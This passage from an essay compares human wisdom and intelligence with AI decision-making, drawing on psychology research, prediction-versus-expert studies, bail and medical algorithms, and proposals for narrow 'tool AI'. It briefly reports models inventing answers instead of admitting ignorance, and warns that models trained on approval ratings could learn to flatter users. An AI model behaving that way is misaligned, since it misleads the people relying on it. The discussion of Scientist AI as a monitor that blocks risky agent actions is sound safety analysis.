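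The definition of wisdom also matters for machines. If wisdom consists of strategies, the orthogonality thesis applies to it as it does to intelligence, and a wiser machine might only be better at pursuing bad goals. If wisdom includes the common good, a wise machine is much safer by definition, but its developers have to give it good values before they can call it wise.

Johnson and colleagues take a position between these. They consider metacognition central to wisdom but not the whole of it. They would rather give machines the right strategies than the "right" values, because people disagree about values and today's values may be mistaken. They add that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and that wise machines might too. This hope seems weak. One explanation they suggest for the link in people is that cooperation benefits those who deal with the same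 partners repeatedly or have a reputation to protect, and a machine that could act unobserved would not have that reason to cooperate.

### Intelligence and wisdom in people

Igor Grossmann, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier tested with colleagues whether wise reasoning is separate from intelligence (*A route to well-being*, 2013). A random sample of Americans read about social conflicts, such as a couple who each wanted a mutual friend to take their side, and said what they thought would happen next. Coders scored the answers for signs of wise reasoning, such as considering each person's point of view, expecting change, looking for a compromise and admitting the limits of one's knowledge.

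People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with life, had better relationships, brooded less and lived longer. Intelligence was not associated with well-being. The effects of wise reasoning were modest. People one standard deviation above average in wise reasoning were typically 0.17 standard deviations above average in life satisfaction and 0.33 below average in brooding. Wise reasoning explained a further 3 to 10 percentage points of the variation in most measures of well-being after the researchers accounted for income, education, occupation and health.

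Wise reasoning had some connection to intelligence. It had a small positive relation to vocabulary (0.25) but almost none to memory for digits (0.01).

Grossmann's study cannot show that wisdom makes people happy, because people in good relationships may find it easier to see both sides of a quarrel. The result also depends on how wisdom is measured. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes a study by Mickler and Staudinger in which wisdom about one's own life did not correlate with well-being. The University of Waterloo's *Solomon's Paradox* summarises the finding that people reason more wisely about others' problems than about their own. Grossmann's participants were discussing strangers, so they may have reasoned more wisely in the study than they do about their own lives.

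### Intelligent people with ordinary biases

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long studied a related gap, between intelligence and rational thinking. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many well-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. One was the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision. For example, people may prefer meat labelled "75% lean" to meat labelled "25% fat".

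Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. Its size "shows very little relation to intelligence", according to *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, by Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak. They found the bias in students' views on 15 political questions, and it was not smaller in the more able half of the group on any of them.

More intelligent people tend to be better at some kinds of rational thinking. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. One problem is to find the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Scores on the test correlate with measures of cognitive ability at about 0.40 to 0.45.

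A critic quoted in *Table of cognitive tasks that do and do not show correlations*, a forum post, objects that Stanovich's students mostly came from the upper half of the ability range, and that narrowing the range lowers correlations. The size of this effect can be estimated. If ability follows a bell curve and researchers test only the top half, its standard deviation falls to about 0.6 of the original. A true correlation r then appears as:

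0.6r / √(1 − r² + 0.36r²)

A true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.25, and one of 0.10 as about 0.06. The objection therefore explains why some of the correlations might be too low, but not why a strong relation would appear as no relation at all.

As Stanovich explains in the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, many biases are independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. Someone who sees only "75% lean" has no hint that the wording matters. An intelligent person might easily correct the bias once she noticed it, so she may lack the metacognition to notice it.

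### Damasio's patients

The separation is more dramatic in people with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man known as EVR, who had been a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour. His IQ was still well above average, but he went bankrupt in a risky business, divorced twice and could take hours to choose a restaurant. In later tests, he gave sensible answers about what people should do in social and moral dilemmas, even though he couldn't make good decisions in his own life.

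Damasio proposed that emotions normally mark options as good or bad, and that these patients had lost the signal. He and his colleagues tested this with a card game, the Iowa gambling task, published in 1994. Players choose from four decks. Two pay $100 a card but cost $1,250 in penalties over ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card and cost $250 in penalties over ten cards, a net gain of $250. Most healthy players gradually moved to the safer decks, while the patients kept returning to the bad ones. A 1997 study found that healthy players began to sweat before choosing a bad deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it.

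Later work weakened this interpretation. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well usually already knew which decks were better, so unconscious feelings may not have guided them. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks begin with several wins, which players must then learn to disregard. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with this kind of damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' trouble with the original game, which many healthy people also play badly, may have been changing a preference they had already formed.

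These criticisms dispute Damasio's explanation but not the facts of EVR's case. However, doctors studied these few patients because their lives had gone wrong, so their cases cannot show how often people with high IQs make ruinous decisions.

### From people to machines

Evidence from humans shows that a high score on an intelligence test does not guarantee wise decisions, though many intelligent people are wise. An AI system's high scores in mathematics are therefore not enough to conclude either that it is wise or that it lacks wisdom.

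Correlations between people are an especially poor guide to what a machine needs. Having lungs does not correlate with running speed, because every runner has them, yet nobody could run without them. Similarly, wise reasoning might depend on abilities that nearly all people share but a machine could lack. EVR's case, by contrast, suggests that human decisions depend on a particular part of the brain, but a machine might do the same work in another way, with or without emotions.

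### Admitting ignorance

The most direct evidence comes from testing the models. Johnson and colleagues write that language models have basic metacognition. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, can tell whether a step has helped. But they often invent an answer instead of saying they do not know, and they misjudge how strong their evidence is.

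Most tests of metacognition measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is useful but not sufficient. A model that gets 60% of questions right and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Ordinary benchmarks discourage a model from admitting ignorance. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, even a wild guess is worth trying. Suppose that a wrong answer instead costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect to earn:

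p − k(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of obscure facts. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model, o4-mini, was slightly more accurate, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 out of 100 and the newer model would score −4.

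Training a model to reason can make it worse at declining questions it should not answer. AbstentionBench (2025) tested 20 models on questions that a careful person would decline, for example because they leave out essential information. Reasoning training made models about 24% worse at declining, on average. These results are more than a year old and may not hold for the models of late 2026. Research on the problem has continued, and *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates humility in agents that encounter conflicting knowledge.

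A harness can supply some of the doubt a model lacks. Johnson and colleagues cite work in which asking a model "could you be wrong?" led it to consider possible errors and biases. But Daphne's most important step was asking herself that question unprompted. Needing the prompt is a weakness, and the research agents that never backtracked far enough had a similar one.

### Choosing how to think

Calibration covers only part of wise metacognition, because it applies to questions with a correct answer. Johnson and colleagues are more interested in how someone coordinates several perspectives when no answer is simply right. They suggest giving models new, detailed versions of the dilemmas psychologists use with people, and scoring the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

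*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) examined one part of wisdom by testing whether nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose a way of reasoning that suited the problem. The models responded to how the problems looked rather than to what the problems required. However, all nine had to answer without extended reasoning, so the result is stronger evidence about their immediate responses than about what they can do.

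Researchers disagree about how well AI models reason about moral questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models showed limited moral reasoning when scored against lists of points that people had written for each case. It also describes a study in which judges rated models' moral reasoning at human level or better under favourable conditions. These results may be compatible, since an answer can impress a reader and still miss points on a list.

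*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) combines questionnaires with tests and games. The games are more informative about wisdom than the questionnaires, because a model that agrees with "I consider other people's views before deciding" may have learned only that agreeing is the better answer.

### Advice that sounds wise

People generally like the advice that models give. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 with popular Reddit comments on 50 requests for personal advice. They rated the models' answers higher on every dimension, even though they often recognised them as AI-written. However, the raters judged only the text, and the study did not measure what happened to people who followed the advice.

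*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with decisions. Each participant had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
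|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Adviser endorsed what the person was doing | 87% | 47% | – |

Participants rated the AI adviser 0.98 standard deviations more rational than the human one. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI adviser would be rated more rational than a randomly chosen human one about three times out of four. The differences in donations were not statistically significant, although the study could have missed a small effect. There is no correct donation, so we cannot tell from the experiment whose advice was wiser. It does show that an adviser can seem much more rational without any clear effect on what people decide.

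The model's advice is hard to interpret. When the researchers asked it directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It may have wisely considered each person's circumstances, or it may have told people what they wanted to hear. Participants could not reliably tell which, because they rated advisers who agreed with them, human or AI, as less manipulative.

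Agreement between raters does not show that they are right. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had people and a language model separately score the reasoning behind AI forecasts of 170 events. More than 94% of the human scores were within one point of the model's on a five-point scale, but both could have given high scores to the same well-written but mistaken reasoning. Testers can wait for the forecast events and check whether the highly rated reasoning was right more often, but they have no comparable check on advice about whether to have a child.

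### Whether wisdom can be trained

The essay *Infinite midwit*, on Adam Mastroianni's blog Experimental History, turns this difficulty into an argument that AI will never be wise:

1. Objective intelligence solves problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, such as finding a cube root. Subjective intelligence deals with vague ones, such as how to live a good life.
2. Developers can train only what they can measure, so they can train objective intelligence but not subjective intelligence.
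3. The two "have nothing to do with each other", so more of one will not produce the other.

Mastroianni says psychologists keep finding a general factor because they test only objective intelligence, like people who search only under a streetlight. His main evidence about AI is its writing, which he finds grammatical but lifeless, and he cites three other writers who agree.

He is right that a general factor in test scores is little evidence about abilities that the tests leave out. But the same point undermines his third step, because if nobody can measure subjective intelligence, he can't know that it is unrelated to the objective kind. Psychologists who have tried to measure something like it, such as Grossmann, found a weak relation to some parts of intelligence. People also use the two together. Someone deciding whether to leave a job to care for her father needs to know what matters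 to her and to work out whether she can pay the rent.

The division into two kinds of problem leaves out many that fall in between. It may be unclear today whether a patient needs surgery or whether a marriage is in trouble, but much clearer in two years. Developers could train a model on how such cases turned out, though the process would be slow and the records incomplete.

Inexact measurements can still be useful in training. Small models trained on scientists' ratings learned to predict the scientists' taste well above chance. People can also improve. In research on Solomon's paradox, people who took a more distant view of their own problems reasoned about them as wisely as they did about other people's.

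Mastroianni's argument is stronger as a warning about what training would reward. Ratings measure what people approve of, and Maier and colleagues found that people think better of advisers who agree with them. A model trained on such ratings could learn to sound wise and flatter its users. Johnson and colleagues share this concern that an answer may "please a human judge for the wrong reasons". They propose rewarding a model only when it both identifies the right strategy, such as admitting ignorance, and carries it out. Lucky or pleasing answers would then be less likely to earn a reward, but somebody wise would still have to decide when a model should be humble and when it should be confident.

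## Replacing wise decisions with narrow predictions

Many decisions may not need a wise machine if a narrow one can predict well enough. A judge who is deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether he will return to court. A doctor who is deciding whether to biopsy a lump has to predict whether it is cancer. A system that predicted these things better than the judge or the doctor might make better decisions without being wise at all. The argument runs as follows:

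1. Good decisions need accurate predictions.
2. In many fields, narrow systems predict better than people.
3. In those fields, narrow systems should therefore make the decisions.

The first step is true of most practical decisions, but a decision may also need other things. Seventy years of evidence support the second step.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared expert judgment with formulas as ways of using the same information about a person to predict outcomes such as success in training. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he reviewed, the formula did at least as well as the expert.

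William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experts did relatively badly when they had information from an interview, which people often expect to be their great advantage.

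The formulas can be very crude. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied rules that add up a few facts without finding the best weight for each. To choose between applicants for graduate school, such a rule might convert each test score and grade average into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, then add the two. Suppose the average applicant has a test score of 650 and a grade average of 3.5, with standard deviations of 100 and 0.2. An applicant with 750 and 3.3 is one standard deviation above the mean on the test and one below on grades, for a total of 0. An applicant with 680 and 3.7 gets 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 and ranks higher.

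Dawes compared experts with rules that used either equal weights or weights a computer had picked at random. People chose which facts the rules used and decided whether each one counted for or against. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and what happened. "Fitted weights" are the best weights for one sample, tested on another.

| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
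|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights sometimes predict better than fitted ones because weights fitted to a small sample also reflect its random quirks. The 0.19 in the last row is uncertain, since Dawes could use the admissions committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. But the pattern also appears in a study where 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, while predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time.

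Dawes explains this by arguing that people know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined biopsies, recorded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula applied to the doctors' own observations did predict survival. People are also inconsistent, so a formula that imitates an expert's usual way of weighing the facts often predicts better than the expert, because it weighs them the same way every time.

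These results support the second step, but not in every field. A 2015 review of diagnostic rules in medicine found that they were rarely better than doctors' clinical judgment. The correlations in the table are also low, so a formula that beats an expert may still be wrong about many people.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail seems to suit the argument well because judges are often legally required to consider little besides risk. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict whether defendants would fail to return to court, based on their charge, criminal record and age. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date.

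Comparing the model with the judges is hard because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If judges jail people for good reasons that the records omit, such as threats made in the courtroom, those people may be more dangerous than they look on paper. A model that released them might do much worse than expected.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while cases reach them more or less at random. Some invented numbers show how the method works:

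1. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court.
2. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 of them miss court.
3. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the researchers pretend to jail the riskiest ten.
4. Seven of those ten had in fact missed court. That leaves 80 released defendants, of whom 11 missed court.

With the same number of people in jail, the model's decisions lead to 11 missed court dates, compared with 14 for the strict judge. This comparison doesn't require guessing unseen outcomes, because the method jails additional people but never releases anyone.

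The paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. In it, using the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. The researchers had to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved, based on similar defendants whom judges released. These estimates are reasonable but less reliable than the comparison of lenient and strict judges.

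A judge may also have aims other than getting defendants to return to court. If she releases a shoplifter who often misses court and jails a man accused of assault who has never missed it, she may be worried about violence rather than bad at predicting. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias, because the comparison leaves out something the judge cares about. They checked for it and found that the model could also reduce violent crime while reducing racial disparities in jailing. Those checks cover the most obvious other aims, but they can't cover every consideration a judge might properly have, such as whether the defendant looks after a disabled parent.

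### What a prediction leaves out

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define prediction as using known information to generate new information, and judgment as working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. A bank's software may predict that a card payment has a 3% chance of being fraudulent. To decide whether to block it, the bank also has to know how bad it is to approve a fraud and how bad it is to embarrass an honest customer at a restaurant, neither of which can be worked out from the 3% figure.

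The same is true of a biopsy. Let p be the chance that a patient has a tumour, and suppose that missing a tumour is k times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. If we count a needless biopsy as one unit of harm, then:

- Waiting has an expected harm of p × k.
- Doing the biopsy has an expected harm of (1 − p) × 1.

The two are equal when p = 1 / (1 + k), so the doctor should do the biopsy if the risk is above that threshold. If a missed tumour counts 19 times as much as a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If it counts four times as much, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* includes 5% in its range of thresholds for sending a breast sample to an expert, and *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses 20% as an example for prostate cancer.

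Now consider a patient with a 10% risk:

| A missed tumour counts as | Threshold | Expected harm of waiting | Expected harm of a biopsy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 needless biopsies | 5% | 1.9 | 0.9 | Biopsy |
| 4 needless biopsies | 20% | 0.4 | 0.9 | Wait |

The prediction is the same in both rows and could be perfectly accurate, but the decisions are opposite. A better model would not help the doctor choose between the rows.

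Who should choose the level of risk that justifies acting depends on who would bear the harm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a patient with young children who wants to find any dangerous cancer while it is curable, and an older patient whose doctor doubts that finding it early would help him. Both attitudes are reasonable, and they lead to different risk thresholds for accepting a biopsy. But Vickers and colleagues consider it unreasonable to demand a risk of more than 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy.

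Even the question of which test is best depends on these weights. In an example that Vickers and colleagues invented, 10% of men with a suspicious blood test have a serious cancer. A second test detects 40% of the serious cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other men. Doctors could biopsy only the men who fail the second test, or biopsy everyone. The "net benefit" of a policy is the share of men in whom it finds a cancer, minus the share who have a needless biopsy multiplied by the odds at the threshold (1/19 at 5%, 1/9 at 10% and 1/4 at 20%). Applying this to their example gives:

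| Threshold | Net benefit of using the test | Net benefit of a biopsy for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 |

The second test does more harm than good at a threshold of 5%, because it misses too many cancers, but it is well worth having at 10% or 20%. Reporting only a test's accuracy therefore does not show that anyone should use it.

Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can work out these weights. That was a fair description of the technology in 2019, but it is less clear now. A language model could interview a patient about her fears and suggest a threshold, much as the small models trained on scientists' ratings learned to predict which ideas the scientists would prefer. Part of the judgment would then become a prediction about what the patient wants. She would still be part of the decision, because the suggestion is right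 only if it matches what she would accept after thinking about it, and she may not know that yet.

Judgment in this economic sense begins only once someone has listed the options and the outcomes. Dawes describes a case where people had to make that list first. In 1974, the police in Denver wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they considered better at stopping an attacker. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused terrible injuries. Each side hired ballistics experts and argued for its preferred bullet.

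Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of values from the question of fact. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and the policymakers said it should stop an attacker, avoid causing serious injury and avoid harming bystanders. Hammond and Adelman then asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on these three criteria, without asking which they would choose. The policymakers could not agree on how much each criterion mattered, so the two researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, and the city council adopted it.

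Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, which is only partly right. When a rule predicts grades, we can check equal weights against the grades, but no measurement could show whether stopping an attacker matters exactly as much as sparing him a serious injury. The weights didn't matter for rejecting the old bullet, because the new one was better on every count. But eight bullets remained that no other bullet beat on both stopping power and harm, and to choose among them, somebody had to decide how much a police officer's safety is worth compared with a suspect's.

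### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

People also have to choose what a system predicts, and a bad choice can be hard to notice because the predictions may be accurate. Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and they used a commercial algorithm to find these patients by predicting how much each patient would cost. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th might qualify if their doctor agreed.

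Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the results in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with about 26% more chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm correctly predicted the lower spending. Of the patients who got extra help, 17.7% were Black. Correcting the disparity would have raised that share to 46.5%.

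The designers had sensible reasons to use cost. The data are easy to get, and Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". Their mistake was to treat what the system spends on a patient as a measure of what the patient needs. According to NIHCM, an American health care research foundation, changing the model so that it also predicted chronic illnesses reduced the bias by 84%. The designers could have made this change without a more powerful model if they had realised that they were predicting the wrong thing.

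In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues recalled in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the models learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was good enough that they died less often than other patients.

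Suppose that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die, and that among pneumonia patients with asthma, 5% die in intensive care but 25% would die at home. The hospital's records contain the 10% and 5% rates but not the 25%, because no doctor sent the patients with asthma home. A model trained on the records would correctly predict that patients with asthma are less likely to die under current practice. But if the hospital used that prediction to send them home, their death rate would rise from 5% to 25%. In Pearl's terms, the model learned an association, while the hospital needed to know the effect of an intervention.

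The researchers noticed the problem only because this model consisted of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern about asthma, and similar patterns that nobody could see.

### When people keep the last word

A common precaution is to have the system recommend and a person decide. Meehl himself gave the classic reason. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. It could not account for the leg, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in its data.

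People too often override an algorithm because they think a case is an exception. In 2023, a team of economists published a study of American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. For 90% of the judges, overriding the algorithm made decisions less accurate than following it would have, and most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to a recent shocking case.

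Other evidence on bail is less favourable to algorithms. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, reported in 2025, judges saw a risk score in only some cases. The score did not make their decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the researchers calculated that letting either the score or a language model decide alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The score used a short list of facts about the defendant, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues trained their model on a large body of local cases. This may explain part of the difference in results. Whether a narrow system predicts better than judges therefore depends on the system and the court.

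Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at the question across many tasks. They collected 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples, and averaged the results:

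- People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64.
- People with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23.
- When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54.

One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks, two of which illustrate the pattern. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it don't, and so replace some of the AI's correct answers with their own wrong ones.

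The comparison with "the better of the two" is demanding because the researchers knew afterwards which was better, whereas a manager often has to choose before anyone has measured. Still, these results count against the assumption that a human check can only help.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older, specialised ones. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as language models, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). In 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where the studies also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, though this figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The researchers checked only 30 papers at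 each stage, so some errors by the agents probably remain. But the pattern is the same as in 2024, although the two analyses share almost no studies.

Both analyses offer tentative evidence that dividing a task between a person and an AI works better than having the person second-guess everything the AI does. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis showed a similar tendency, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance, far too few to be sure. The studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so the division itself may not explain the better results.

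A large trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden divided the work between radiologists and an AI system. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, the AI first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist then read each low-risk scan and two read each high-risk scan, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this arrangement detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. False alarms hardly increased. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would have done alone.

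Almost all these studies measure the accuracy of predictions, and prediction is the part of a decision that narrow systems do best. They do not show that people are useless at deciding what to do about a prediction. A doctor may be worse than a model at estimating a patient's risk and still be the right person to help him decide whether 10% is too high. She would do more good by discussing how much risk he should accept than by adjusting the model's estimate, unless she has noticed something important that the model does not take into account.

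### Keeping AI narrow on purpose

Some researchers would extend this division of labour to all advanced AI, with machines supplying knowledge and skill and people setting the goals.

Eric Drexler proposed one version in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that companies could build many services, each of which does a bounded task and then stops, rather than a single agent with its own goals. One service might propose treatments for a disease, another predict their side effects and a third check the other two for mistakes. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, including designing new services. People would choose what to ask for and which proposal to accept.

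In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues instead proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that produces theories to explain the data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. It would give probabilities rather than a single confident answer and have no goals in the world. Besides helping scientists, it could act as a safeguard on other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high.

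In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold is highly skilled at one task but has no autonomy, and a self-driving car has autonomy but no generality. Aguirre would encourage "tool AI" of these kinds, and would use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to discourage systems with all three properties.

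These proposals fit the orthogonality thesis, because if high intelligence can go with bad goals, it is safer to build intelligence without goals than to hope that the goals turn out well. They also fit the evidence that narrow systems can be superb within their field. But nobody has yet built Drexler's services or Scientist AI on the proposed scale, so the case for them rests mostly on argument.

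A common objection is that agents will outcompete tools. Gwern Branwen set it out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool that recommends trades has to wait for someone to approve each one, while an agent can trade immediately. An agent can also choose which experiments to run and which data to collect, so it may learn faster than a tool that learns only from the data people give it. These advantages would help companies that use agents beat those that use tools.

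Vaccaro and colleagues' results lend some support to this. If a company's AI is right 73% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an employee checking its work, the company has a reason to remove the employee. Turning a tool into an agent is also easy. Someone with a system that answers questions well can ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action automatically, and ask again. Harnesses already do something like this with language models.

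Competition does not determine everything, though. Doing a biopsy a second sooner has little benefit, and societies have long forbidden profitable shortcuts, such as selling drugs without trials. Aguirre proposes changing the law so that the risky combination stops being profitable. That could work if governments enforced the law, including against companies in rival countries, but whether they would is more a political question than a technical one. The objection looks right about what will happen without such rules, since companies have been building agents as fast as they can.

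Another objection applies even if every government cooperates, because somebody has to choose the tools and combine their answers. Suppose the mayor of a river town has three excellent systems, which predict floods, house prices and traffic. She still has to decide whether to move 400 families away from the river. She would have to notice for herself that many of these families have lived there for generations, and that a system predicting what happens to old people when they lose their neighbours might have been more useful than the one for traffic. An AI that could notice and weigh such things would have much of the judgment that the proposals meant to leave to people.

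Scientist AI has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Someone must decide what counts as serious harm and how high a probability is too high. Blocking an agent's action when the chance of harm reaches 1% treats the harm as 99 times as bad as losing a harmless action. That threshold would be far too lax for an action that might start a pandemic and far too strict for one that might annoy a customer.

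Defenders of narrow AI can accept all this because they want people to make these choices, but people may not make them. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) use an economic model to show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve them. Working out what matters takes time and effort, so people may be tempted to accept whatever the system suggests. A mayor who receives a tidy recommendation from several AI services working together may sign it without asking what it left out. Whoever set the services' defaults would then have chosen the goals.

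### When substitution works

A narrow system can replace a wise decision-maker when the wise part of the decision is already finished. That requires several things:

- The system predicts what people want to know, and not a convenient substitute that drifts away from it for some groups. The health algorithm failed here.
- The data show what would happen under each option, or someone can find out by experiment. The pneumonia model failed here.
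- People with a right to decide have agreed how bad each kind of mistake is, so that a threshold can express it. If the answer varies from person to person, as it does with biopsies, each person can set her own.
- New cases resemble the old ones, and somebody checks that they still do. This is close to the regularity that expert intuition needs.
- Mistakes come to light soon enough, and do little enough damage, for people to correct the system.

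The conditions come in degrees, and most real decisions meet some and not others:

| Decision | Do the data show what each option leads to? | Can people settle the weights in advance? | What a narrow system can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a card payment | Mostly, since customers soon report frauds and wrongly blocked cards | Yes, since most of the harm is money or inconvenience | Nearly all of it |
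| Doing a biopsy | Yes for patients who have one, less so for the rest | Only patient by patient | The estimate of risk |
| Releasing a defendant | Only for people whom judges release | In part, through the law | The estimate of risk, and perhaps the easy cases |
| Choosing patients for extra care | Yes, if the system predicts illness and the benefit of care | In part, since people disagree about fairness | The ranking, once people have chosen what to rank by |
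| Moving a town away from a river | Hardly, since few towns have done it | No | The flood forecast |

The card payment needed judgment too, but a bank can make that judgment once and reuse it for millions of payments. The mayor will probably make her decision only once, for one town. Her decision is also one of the intractable problems, because the values at stake have no common scale. A better flood forecast would still help her a great deal. If it showed that the river would flood the houses every second winter, there might be little left to argue about.
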